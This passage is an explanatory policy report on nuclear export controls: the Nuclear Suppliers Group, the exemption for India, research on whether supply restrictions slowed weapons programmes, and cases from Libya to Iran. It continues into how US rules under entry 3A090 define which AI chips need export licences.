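| India | 1956 | May 1974 | Suppliers' guidelines, February 1978 | Almost 4 years |
| Pakistan | About 1976 | 1978 | Detailed centrifuge entry, February 1984 | About 6 years |
| Iraq | Early 1980s | Mid-1991 | Dual-use list, 1992 | About 1 year |
| Khan network | About 1987 | October 2003 to February 2004 | Resolution 1540, April 2004 | About 6 months |

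Governments became much quicker to write a new rule once a case was public, but not much quicker to expose cases, and the network had been selling for about sixteen years by the time the ship was stopped. Writing rules faster was also of limited use against programmes that had already received their equipment. India still had its plutonium after the 1978 guidelines, and Pakistan's plant stayed open after the 1984 entry.

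### Controls on goods that are on no list

A careful buyer can read any published list and order goods just outside it. Catch-all controls deal with this by requiring exporters to get a licence for an unlisted item if it is, or may be, intended for a nuclear weapons programme.

The United States and members of the European Union had catch-all rules in the 1990s. The Nuclear Suppliers Group added a catch-all to its dual-use guidelines at its 2004 meeting in Gothenburg, Sweden. Each member has to implement it through national law, and the details differ by country.

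The control typically applies in either of two cases. In the first, the company knows, or has reason to suspect, what the customer is doing. Suppose a manufacturer receives an order for unlisted vacuum pumps from a trading firm, and an engineer there learns that the pumps are for a secret enrichment plant. The manufacturer must then stop and apply for a licence. In the second, the government knows something that the company does not. It tells the manufacturer that the order requires a licence, without necessarily revealing the intelligence behind the warning.

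With a catch-all power, Britain could have stopped the 1978 inverters as soon as officials learned who wanted them, without first changing its list. The Dutch government could have done more than object to the maker of the steel tubes. But a catch-all cannot help when neither the company nor the government knows the real use. A buyer with a plausible story and a respectable intermediary may still obtain the goods, and a prosecutor may find it hard to prove what the seller knew. Companies also face more uncertainty than they do with a list, because they have to judge whether a customer is honest and cannot do so by checking technical limits.

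### The exemption for India

India tested nuclear weapons again in May 1998, and Pakistan followed. The Nuclear Suppliers Group met that October and reaffirmed its guidelines, under which India could not buy reactors or fuel unless it opened all its nuclear activities to inspection. Ten years later the group exempted India from that condition.

The change began with a joint statement by the United States and India in July 2005. Washington wanted India as a strategic partner, partly because of China's growing power, and both governments saw commercial benefits in nuclear trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so the United States had to persuade every member. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to hold out before the group adopted the exemption in September 2008.

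Members may now sell India trigger-list and dual-use items for safeguarded civilian plants. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, accept an IAEA safeguards agreement for the civilian ones and sign an Additional Protocol. It also promised to strengthen its export controls, follow the group's guidelines and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Members report the trigger-list sales they approve and consult regularly about the arrangement.

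India's commitments had some value. Under its separation plan, 14 of 22 power reactors then operating or under construction would come under safeguards, and India, which had a large nuclear industry, agreed to follow export rules it had long criticised. But the military plants remained closed to inspectors. Imported fuel for civilian reactors could also free Indian uranium for weapons, which mattered because India was short of uranium at the time. Some critics wanted supply to end automatically if India conducted another nuclear test. The members agreed only that they could meet if they thought it necessary.

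The exemption for India was not based on general criteria that another country could meet. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. China, which had joined the group in 2004, later sold Pakistan more reactors, arguing that an earlier agreement covered them. The group had formed because of India's 1974 nuclear test and had spent years moving towards full-scope safeguards, yet it waived them for India. The most convincing explanation is that India had become too important to the United States and other suppliers for them to keep refusing it.

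India applied to join the group in 2016, as did Pakistan, but has not been admitted. World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* reports that the members meeting in Seoul that June decided only to keep discussing the participation of states outside the treaty. The Indian think tank CAPSS (2026) points out that India has the support of most members, including the United States, Russia, France and Britain, but that the group's rules require consensus. China has been the most prominent opponent. The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* reports that Slovakia has since reaffirmed its support for India's bid.

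### The complaint that suppliers form a cartel

Many developing countries see the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a cartel of rich exporters that decides who may have nuclear technology. They accepted inspections under the NPT in return for access to peaceful nuclear energy, and then a smaller group, meeting in private, added further conditions. In *Safeguards* (2025), the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT, mostly developing countries outside the big military alliances, makes the legal argument that suppliers should not restrict nuclear transfers to treaty members whose nuclear activities are all under safeguards.

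The same paper calls for a ban on nuclear assistance to states outside the treaty, "without exception". That would rule out the arrangement with India, which belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement but not to the treaty. The two demands are consistent, since both would make treaty membership the condition for nuclear trade. At the 2026 review conference, the Non-Aligned Movement again complained of "undue restrictions", including through "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes".

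The dispute has also reached the UN General Assembly. Maletta (2025), a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traces it through three resolutions on cooperation in peaceful uses. China submitted the 2024 resolution, although it is a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the resolution emphasises that measures against proliferation should not hamper peaceful cooperation.

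The group acknowledges the complaints about secrecy but denies wanting to deprive others of nuclear technology. It says it does not limit supply or vote on individual licences. It also says that few treaty members have been refused listed items, and that almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. The group applies the same assurances to its own members, most of which import nuclear goods.

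The comparison with a cartel is partly fair. A commercial cartel restricts output to raise prices, and there is little sign that the group does this. But its members write rules for customers who have no vote, and their refusal notices make it harder for a rejected buyer to find another seller. Outsiders also cannot easily check the claim about refusals, because members exchange the notices confidentially. Iraq, however, had the full safeguards that the non-aligned states regard as sufficient, and it still used ordinary imports to build a secret programme. Removing every restriction on buyers with full safeguards would bring that weakness back.

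### The group in 2025 and 2026

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, with 48 member governments including the United States, Russia and China, marked its fiftieth anniversary at a meeting in Cape Town in July 2025. The *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), published by South Africa's foreign ministry (DIRCO), reaffirms the group's guidelines and mentions a discussion of the "current global geopolitical environment". It announces no new condition of supply and does not single out any country's nuclear programme. In 2019, by contrast, the members publicly backed efforts to rid the Korean Peninsula of nuclear weapons.

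In 2024 the group's members finished a five-year review of their arrangements for enrichment technology and decided that no change was needed, according to a statement Argentina delivered for the group at the treaty's review conference (Tropepi, 2026, *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*). Other countries still want to join. Namibia, a major uranium exporter, planned in 2025 to lobby the group's chair and the head of the IAEA to support its application, according to Windhoek Express' *Namibia to join Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

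In 2025, the Nuclear Suppliers Group adjusted its dual-use list's entry for turboexpanders, machines that cool a gas by expanding it through a turbine. It lowered the temperature range to match how the machines actually operate and added helium to the gases covered. According to a Nuclear Suppliers Group presentation (2026), the group posts such changes on its website each year, but the IAEA publishes them officially only every three years. Each government chooses which publication to act on. The latest official lists came out on 21 April 2026, so a change agreed in 2023 could have taken almost three years to reach some countries' export laws.

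## What nuclear supply controls achieved

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters he feared the number of nuclear powers would grow from four to 10 by 1970 and to 15 or 20 by 1975. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

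The gap between forecast and outcome is weak evidence of what export controls achieved. Kennedy was describing what might happen "unless we are successful", so his forecast was partly an argument for the policies that followed. The suppliers' rules also cannot explain why so few countries built a bomb in the 1960s. In 1970 there were six nuclear-armed states, counting Israel, and the trigger list did not yet exist. The Nuclear Suppliers Group came later still, and Stewart argues that it did not become a complete, working system until the 1990s.

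Nobody can observe how many countries would have built a bomb without the controls, so it is hard to say how much of the later restraint was due to them. Several other things were also discouraging governments from building one at the time.

### Other reasons for restraint

Most countries never tried to build a bomb. Some had no enemy that would justify the cost, and others, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, mainly credits the United States with creating a political climate in which would-be nuclear states held back. He also describes "nuclear hedging", which means keeping the ability to build a bomb fairly quickly without building one. A hedging state may already have the equipment that export controls are supposed to deny it.

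Sanctions are another rival explanation. Since the late 1970s the United States has threatened to cut off aid to countries that seek nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat works best on countries that depend on Washington, most of which never start a programme. The countries that start one anyway and are sanctioned have the least to lose, so sanctions look useless if we study only the cases where they were imposed. Export controls are hard to assess for the same reason. If a government gives up the idea of a bomb because it expects suppliers to refuse, there is no refused licence in the records.

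In a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, one reviewer argued that the United States and the Soviet Union "colluded" to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Two other reviewers complained that research on American policy had paid too little attention to suppliers.

The effects of supply controls and alliances are hard to separate, even in a single case. In the mid-1970s South Korea arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to withhold nuclear financing and hinted that the wider alliance was at risk, and Seoul cancelled the purchase in early 1976. The United States blocked the sale as an ally of the supplier, but it could do so only because South Korea relied on American troops. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) likewise treats the spread of weapons as depending on suppliers, buyers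 and the great powers that thwart sales between them.

### Foreign help and the odds of a bomb

No one can observe what would have happened without the controls, so one alternative is to compare countries. If supply matters, those that received more nuclear help should have been more likely to get the bomb.

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) tested this on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. It examined what Kroenig called sensitive assistance, which means helping a country design a weapon, supplying a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or helping to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The data contain 5,901 entries, one per country per year. The statistical model estimates the chance that a country without nuclear weapons acquires them in a given year, and how much each factor multiplies that chance. Kroenig also ran the model on only the 18 countries that had a weapons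 programme.

| Factor | Effect on the chance, 156 countries | Effect on the chance, 18 countries with a programme |
|---|---|---|
| Having received sensitive assistance | 8.1 times | 4.4 times |
| Making steel at home and having over 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity | 31 times | 26 times |
| One point more democratic on a 20-point scale | 1.12 times | 1.12 times |

Writers often quote this study's figure of 8.1 times as an increase of 711 percent. The estimate is much less precise than it looks, because only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig's standard errors imply a 95 percent range of roughly 2 to 28 times for all countries, and 1.1 to 17 times for those with a programme. He still found an effect when he left out China, Israel and Pakistan one at a time, so no single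 country accounts for the result.

A bigger problem is establishing cause and effect, because a state that has already decided to build a bomb will look harder for help, and a friendly supplier may help it for that very reason. To account for differences between recipients and other countries, Kroenig matched each observation of a recipient with a similar one from a country that had received no help. The estimated effect then grew to more than 1,200 percent. But he could match only on factors he had measured, such as income, rivalries and alliances, and he had not measured a government's determination to get the bomb. The drop from 8.1 to 4.4 when he looked only at countries with a programme suggests that some of the larger figure reflects which countries were already seeking weapons.

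Some of the cases fit the argument badly. Kroenig says Egypt failed because suppliers kept refusing to help it, yet his list of 12 recipients includes Egypt, which got French help with reprocessing from 1980. Japan, Brazil, Taiwan and Algeria are also on the list and have no nuclear weapons. India is not on it because his definition excludes research reactors such as CIRUS, which produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test.

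Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed. The effect was strongest for countries that also faced a security threat. Fuhrmann reasoned that a civilian programme provides trained scientists and equipment, which make a bomb seem more feasible when a leader later feels threatened.

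If Fuhrmann is right, the ordinary reactor trade is dangerous even with the safeguards that suppliers attach to it. Miller disagreed in his later article *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, which covers countries that were generating nuclear electricity or building reactors for it. He accepted that such a programme increases a country's technical capacity. But he argued that it also draws attention from foreign governments, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and gives the country a costly industry that sanctions could cut off from fuel and parts. The two findings are partly compatible because Fuhrmann counted many kinds of agreement and Miller studied only electricity programmes.

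Later studies have not settled the matter. Countries that received more technical help from the IAEA on enrichment, reprocessing and related work were more likely to have weapons programmes. Mattiacci and Jones, whose model allows for states giving up their programmes, found that having the technical basis for a bomb makes a state more likely to pursue and acquire one. However, Mark Bell re-examined the main variables in this literature in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) and found that few gave robust results or did much to predict which countries would seek weapons. Because there are so few nuclear-armed states to study, the direction of these findings is more reliable than their size.

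The evidence is strongest for restricting enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and weapon designs, because these directly provide the hardest steps in building a weapon. The evidence on reactors is much more divided. In Kroenig's table, a country's own industry has the largest effect, and foreign suppliers cannot withdraw it.

### Whether the treaty made a difference

Studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have a similar selection problem. Countries that do not want nuclear weapons find it easy to sign, so members would probably have fewer weapons programmes than non-members even if the treaty had no effect.

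Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated each country's willingness to make such commitments from its record of joining other treaties. After accounting for that willingness, they found that members were still less likely than non-members to pursue nuclear weapons. They also tallied 13 quantitative studies of the treaty. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the American think tank CSIS, describes the results of those studies as varied. It also questions whether statistics can isolate the treaty's effect, because nearly every country has joined and nobody can rerun history without it.

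CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has succeeded in making nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. Iraq tried and failed. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, though it had been making plutonium for years before it left.

Even if the treaty had a clear effect, export controls could not be given all the credit, because the treaty combines a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, inspections, rules for exporters and access to peaceful technology, and no study has cleanly separated them. Offering access may have done more to limit proliferation than refusing exports. Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, used case studies of governments' decisions to argue that offers of nuclear technology persuaded states to join the treaty, which made seeking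 weapons later less attractive. Research like Kroenig's and Fuhrmann's would miss this benefit if it counted only what recipients did with the technology. This is encouraging for conditional supply, but suppliers need to have something buyers want and cannot easily get elsewhere.

### Simpler machines and slower programmes

R. Scott Kemp, a former science adviser on non-proliferation at the US State Department, made the most direct attack on supply controls. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argued that nearly any state could now build a basic 1960s-style gas centrifuge without foreign help or controlled goods. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. By his count, reported in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), 14 countries had obtained centrifuges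 "using only a minimum of technical and human resources".

*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp as writing that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. It would run on a single diesel generator, whereas a wartime enrichment plant used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Such a small plant is also very hard to find, so a state that avoids importing parts may avoid detection too.

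American officials had worried about this from the start. More than fifty years earlier, a company working for the Atomic Energy Commission had concluded that it "would not be too difficult" to build a small secret centrifuge plant, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). The officials did expect a country building one to face complex technical problems.

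Weapons programmes slowed down, although they should have become faster if the technology became so much easier. The political scientist Jacques Hymans counted seven countries that started dedicated weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that had started since then, only three had succeeded by 2012, and those three took about 17 years on average.

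Hymans blames bad management. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), he argues that building a bomb requires scientists and engineers who can work to professional standards, report failures and correct one another. Many later programmes were in countries whose rulers ran the state through personal loyalty. These rulers set impossible deadlines, promoted favourites and punished people for bad news, which wrecked the organisations doing the work. On this account, buying better equipment would not have helped much, and a foreign threat might even have backfired by uniting the scientists behind their leader.

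His averages cannot show that management was the main cause, because the later programmes tended to be in badly run states and also faced the treaty, safeguards and a growing list of export controls. Still, his explanation fits Kemp's evidence well. Kemp told MIT News that the remaining hard part is knowing how to run a research and development programme, and named Libya and possibly Iraq as states held back by their own institutions.

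### Stopping a programme or slowing it down

In *Frustration and Delay* (2019), Lisa Langdon Koch made the main case that supply controls delay nuclear programmes. She argued that critics had focused on whether the controls stop programmes and neglected their secondary effects. A state that cannot buy what it wants has to make its own version, choose another technical route or turn to smugglers. Each can delay its programme by years. Home-made parts fail, smuggled ones may be late or defective, and the engineers have to adapt the design to whatever arrives.

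Kemp and Koch are answering different questions. Kemp asks whether a country could eventually enrich uranium without controlled imports, and his evidence that many could is strong. But some of the countries he counts, such as Italy and Sweden, had advanced engineering industries and could do without foreign parts. Pakistan, Iraq, Libya and Iran all sought equipment, or the means to make it, from abroad. They spent heavily and took serious risks to get it, which would be odd if they could have built a simple centrifuge themselves.

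The likely reason is that these governments lacked what Kemp calls the hard part. They used foreign designs and components to make up for weak research organisations, so a supplier's refusal hurt them more than it would have hurt Sweden. Kemp allows that technology barriers can make a state's internal weaknesses worse, which concedes a good part of Koch's argument. Controls probably have little effect on a competent, determined state and a larger effect on a badly organised one that relies on imports.

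Still, not every slow programme can be attributed to refused licences. Koch's earlier dissertation, *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs* (2014), modelled governments' decisions to speed up their programmes. Governments with weak civilian control over the military were less likely to do so, while those with an independent nuclear agency were more likely. External threat mattered much more for starting a programme than for its later pace.

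By her timeline, even Pakistan took 17 years to get from its first decision to a bomb it could deliver by aircraft, the same as Hymans's average for later programmes. The programme began in 1972, and the government decided to speed it up in 1975 and again in 1977. Pakistan produced highly enriched uranium in 1983, tested a device without a nuclear explosion in 1986 and could deliver a bomb in 1989.

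Other governments made poor use of the years of delay, and Pakistan still built a bomb. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment work, then resumed it in 1981 because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Kroenig records that between 1981 and 1986 China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design. Western suppliers were tightening their rules at the time, but China belonged to neither the treaty nor the suppliers' group.

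Delay seems to have helped in Argentina and Brazil. The two rivals both had secret enrichment work and trouble buying sensitive technology, and neither had built a bomb when civilian governments took over in the 1980s. Those governments improved relations and agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear material. The controls did not create the new governments or end the rivalry, but an unfinished programme was easier to give up than an arsenal would have been.

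Petrovics (2018), in *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, analysed more than 8,000 country-year observations from 1945 to 2012 and found that policies to reverse a weapons programme worked by reducing a state's demand for the bomb, above all by easing its security concerns, rather than by reducing its capability. Many common forms of pressure were more likely to encourage a programme than to end it. Delaying a programme is therefore most useful when someone uses the time to change what the government wants. Supply controls seem to have delayed several programmes by years, mostly in poorly organised states, and to account for only a small part of the restraint shown by other states.

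### Libya and Iraq

Libya sought nuclear weapons from the 1970s and had oil money to pay for them. It tried and failed to buy a bomb, and its own enrichment research made little progress. It then ordered a plant of about 10,000 centrifuges from the Khan network. After Libya renounced its weapons programme in December 2003, American, British and IAEA experts found a weapon design and many centrifuge parts, some still in their crates. The rotors for the large plant had not arrived. Libya had set up only a few small groups of centrifuges and had enriched no significant amount of uranium.

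Suppliers' refusals had pushed Libya towards a single black-market seller, which left it exposed when intelligence agencies penetrated that network. But a better-run programme could have made much more of what it received. The long delay mattered because Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, came to want an end to sanctions and better relations with the West more than he wanted the bomb. Libya's secret talks with Washington and London had begun months before the centrifuge shipment was seized in October 2003. The seizure probably hurried his decision to give up the programme by showing how much the two governments knew.

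Rebels killed Gaddafi in 2011 after a NATO air campaign, which made Libya's disarmament a weaker example for other states. North Korea's government publicly said that Libya had been tricked into disarming.

Refusals and mismanagement again combined to hinder the nuclear program in Iraq. According to Kroenig, the Iraqis tried centrifuges, chemical enrichment, ion exchange and lasers between 1981 and 1991, and settled on electromagnetic separation. That method was slow and used a lot of power, but Iraq could build much of the equipment itself. Koch describes this kind of costly detour. By the time of the Gulf War in January 1991, Iraq had spent billions of dollars and had not made enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb.

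The 1991 Gulf War stopped Iraq's nuclear programme, not export controls. Inspectors then destroyed the equipment while UN sanctions restricted imports, and the American-led force that invaded in 2003 found that Iraq had not rebuilt the programme. Restricting imports worked far better in those twelve years than in the 1980s. Almost every government took part, the restrictions covered ordinary industrial goods, and for much of the period inspectors could go where they liked. Few countries would accept such terms without having lost a war, and ordinary Iraqis suffered greatly under the sanctions.

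### North Korea

Supply controls could block much less of North Korea's program. The country mined its own uranium and in 1986 started a reactor at Yongbyon that used natural uranium and graphite, so it did not need enriched fuel or heavy water. Its engineers followed the general design of a British reactor whose details had been public since the 1950s. They also built a reprocessing plant next to the Yongbyon reactor.

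North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, used plutonium, so its first bomb did not come from the Pakistani enrichment help that Kroenig's data list as starting in 1997. That help gave the country a second route to a bomb, which was easier to hide.

The most effective delay came from a large conditional supply deal, in which North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium plants under inspection in return for fuel oil and two modern power reactors. The freeze held for eight years. Work on the reactors ran far behind schedule, relations stayed hostile, and in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing enrichment. The agreement collapsed, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and took plutonium from the stored fuel. The freeze had kept North Korea from obtaining a good deal of plutonium, but it had not changed the country's reasons for wanting a bomb.

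### Iran before and after the strikes

Iran had centrifuge designs from Khan's associates by about 1987 but did not begin enriching uranium at Natanz until 2006, first in a small pilot plant and then, in 2007, in the main plant. In 2009 Kroenig cited an American intelligence estimate that Iran might be able to produce nuclear weapons as early as that year, but Iran still had none in 2025.

Iran's own choices explain much of the delay. The IAEA and American intelligence both concluded that Iran had run an organised weapons effort until 2003 and then halted it. Afterwards it behaved like Levite's hedging states, building up its ability to enrich uranium without making a weapon. Procurement problems, unreliable early centrifuges and sabotage slowed it further, and nobody has convincingly shown how much each of these causes contributed.

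The delay gave diplomats time to reach the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran accepted closer inspection and tight limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The estimated time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. The deal also set up a channel through which Iran could lawfully import nuclear and dual-use goods, if the other parties and the Security Council approved. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 percent by 2021.

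On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its leading nuclear scientists. Nine days later American aircraft bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at a complex at Isfahan. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That contains

441 × 0.6 ≈ 265 kilograms of uranium-235,

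or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade was already done, so a small hidden plant of the kind Kemp describes could finish the job.

Bombing destroyed equipment that export controls had failed to keep out, but it also left inspectors unable to monitor the uranium. The UN's old sanctions, including bans on nuclear supplies, returned that September at the request of Britain, France and Germany. Russia and China rejected the move, which left the suppliers divided over a country they had once restricted together. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and in mid-2026 inspectors still could not visit the bombed sites. Iran may need years to replace its enrichment plants. Export controls cannot recover the uranium it had already enriched, and it is more urgent to know what has happened to that material.

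## How the United States decides which AI chips need a licence

A company that wants to sell an AI chip abroad first looks it up in a control list, as an exporter of reactor tubes does. The American list identifies AI chips mainly by speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that issues export licences, has repeatedly rewritten its chip rules since October 2022, often because sellers or buyers had found a lawful way around the previous version.

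AI chips fall under entry 3A090. Most are made in Taiwan, but under the "foreign direct product" rule, a chip made abroad with certain American technology needs the same licence as one shipped from the United States.

The list entry determines only whether a sale needs a licence. Officials judge the application under other rules, which may set a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or neither. Changing those rules can therefore make an almost unobtainable chip available, even if the list stays the same.

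### Speed and density

Entry 3A090 measures a chip's speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations the chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The formula includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers can often perform 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

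The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the full calculation. The basic step in running a neural network, multiplying two numbers and adding a third, counts as two operations. Exporters use the highest speed the manufacturer claims, but they must ignore "sparse" figures, which assume that the chip can skip numbers that are zero. Datasheets often print the sparse figure, which can be twice as high.

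Take two chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. The H100 came out in 2022, and the H20 is a slower version for China. On 16-bit numbers their scores are

H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

H20: 148 × 16 ≈ 2,400 (2,368 before rounding).

Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is on the list, so the H100 is over the line by a factor of more than three and the H20 is at half of it. But a speed limit alone would be easy to get around, because a customer could buy more chips that were each a little slower. The entry therefore has a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. Only silicon with the three-dimensional transistors of modern chips counts, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap, old-fashioned silicon. The H100 and H20 both have about 814 square millimetres, which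 gives densities of

15,824 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4 for the H100, and

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9 for the H20.

A data-centre chip is on the list if it fits any row of this table.

| Paragraph of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

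If a manufacturer divided the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is under 4,800. But the density of each would still be 19.4, so the second row would cover them. To get each chip's TPP below 1,600, the manufacturer would need to divide the design into ten, and the customer would then have to connect ten times as many chips.

The H20 narrowly misses two of the rows, the third by 32 points of TPP and the fourth by 0.3 of density, and fits none of the others. It falls outside the rows partly because it is a large chip that is much slower than its size would allow. If Nvidia had put the same speed on 700 square millimetres of silicon, the density would have been 3.4 and the chip would have needed a licence.

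The different thresholds cause some confusion. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says the H100 and its successor, the H200, exceed the threshold by "almost 10x". That is right for the 1,600 threshold, below which no data-centre chip is listed, but the chips exceed the 4,800 threshold by a factor of 3.3. Both 3A090.a and 3A090.b cover data-centre chips, with 3A090.b covering the less powerful ones, but Tom's Hardware describes 3A090.b as covering chips that are not meant for data centres.

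Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Above that, the seller can often avoid a full licence by notifying the bureau and waiting 25 days to see whether it objects. The exemption below 4,800 keeps most gaming hardware off the list, but Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, was fast enough to be covered in 2023. Nvidia soon released a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP just under 4,800.

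### The first two rules and the chips built to fit them

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export its two best data-centre chips, the A100 and the new H100, to China. On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau justified the rule by citing China's military modernisation and its policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the armed forces draw on civilian technology.

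The 2022 rule applied to chips that scored 4,800 or more on an earlier version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule considered data-exchange speed because developers split a large training run among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so the government had evidently set the thresholds to cover it.

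Nvidia responded with the A800, which matched the A100 in 16-bit arithmetic but had slower connections, and later with the H800, a similarly modified version of the H100. Chinese companies could buy both without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that chips outside its 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It stopped using connection speed as a criterion and added performance density. From November 2023, Nvidia needed a licence to sell the A800 or H800 to Chinese buyers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market*.

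The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia, and to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. Reports had shown Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. Applications for most of the added countries had a presumption of approval, so the requirement there mainly let officials see who was buying.

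Companies had complained that only a handful of specialists could understand the 2022 rule and that it took effect too quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected the first complaint but simplified the text anyway. It answered the second by saying that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chips. A single government can act faster than a committee that needs all its members to agree. The bureau extended its controls to the A800 within a year, while the Zangger Committee took about six years to publish its detailed centrifuge entry after Pakistan's purchases became known.

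### The H20 and what TPP leaves out

Within weeks of the 2023 rule, Nvidia had samples of three new chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, wrote that they were "perfectly straddling the line" and calculated that one of them would be over 20 percent faster than the banned H100 at running large language models.

That seems impossible for a chip with less than a sixth of the H100's TPP. The explanation is memory. To generate text, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory again and again, and it often spends more time waiting for them than calculating. TPP does not count memory. The H20's could deliver 4 terabytes a second, according to Appuals' *NVIDIA Readies At Least 3 New Hopper AI GPUs*, while the H100's manages about 3.35. The ratio is

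4 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 1.2,

which matches the advantage SemiAnalysis found. For training, which involves more arithmetic for each number read, the H20 is much the weaker chip. Tom's Hardware puts it at between 3.3 and 6.7 times slower than the H100 in AI work generally.

In December 2024 the government began to control the fast memory itself, through a third paragraph of the entry, 3A090.c. But this paragraph exempts memory packaged with a processor. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy the memory separately, but could still buy it without one when it was attached to an H20.

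The Institute for Progress argued in *The H20 Problem* that running models had become central to improving them as well as using them, and that the government should use its existing powers to block the H20 immediately. Nvidia often made the opposing argument, that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deny revenue to Chinese chip makers. The government followed each argument in turn. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence for China, although the chip's TPP had not changed and it was still below every control threshold. Nvidia wrote off billions of dollars of inventory. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue from these sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

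The April decision applied to a product that was not on any list, as catch-all controls do in the nuclear trade. It stopped the sales faster than a new threshold could have, but it also meant that companies could no longer rely on the published thresholds to tell whether a chip needed a licence.

### Two rules of January 2025

By late 2024 officials were more worried about chips reaching China through other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published five days before President Biden left office, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Close allies would have had easy access, most other countries would have faced limits on the computing power they could import, and China and other countries under an American arms embargo would have remained barred. The rule also put model weights on the control list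 for the first time, but only the unpublished weights of the most advanced models.

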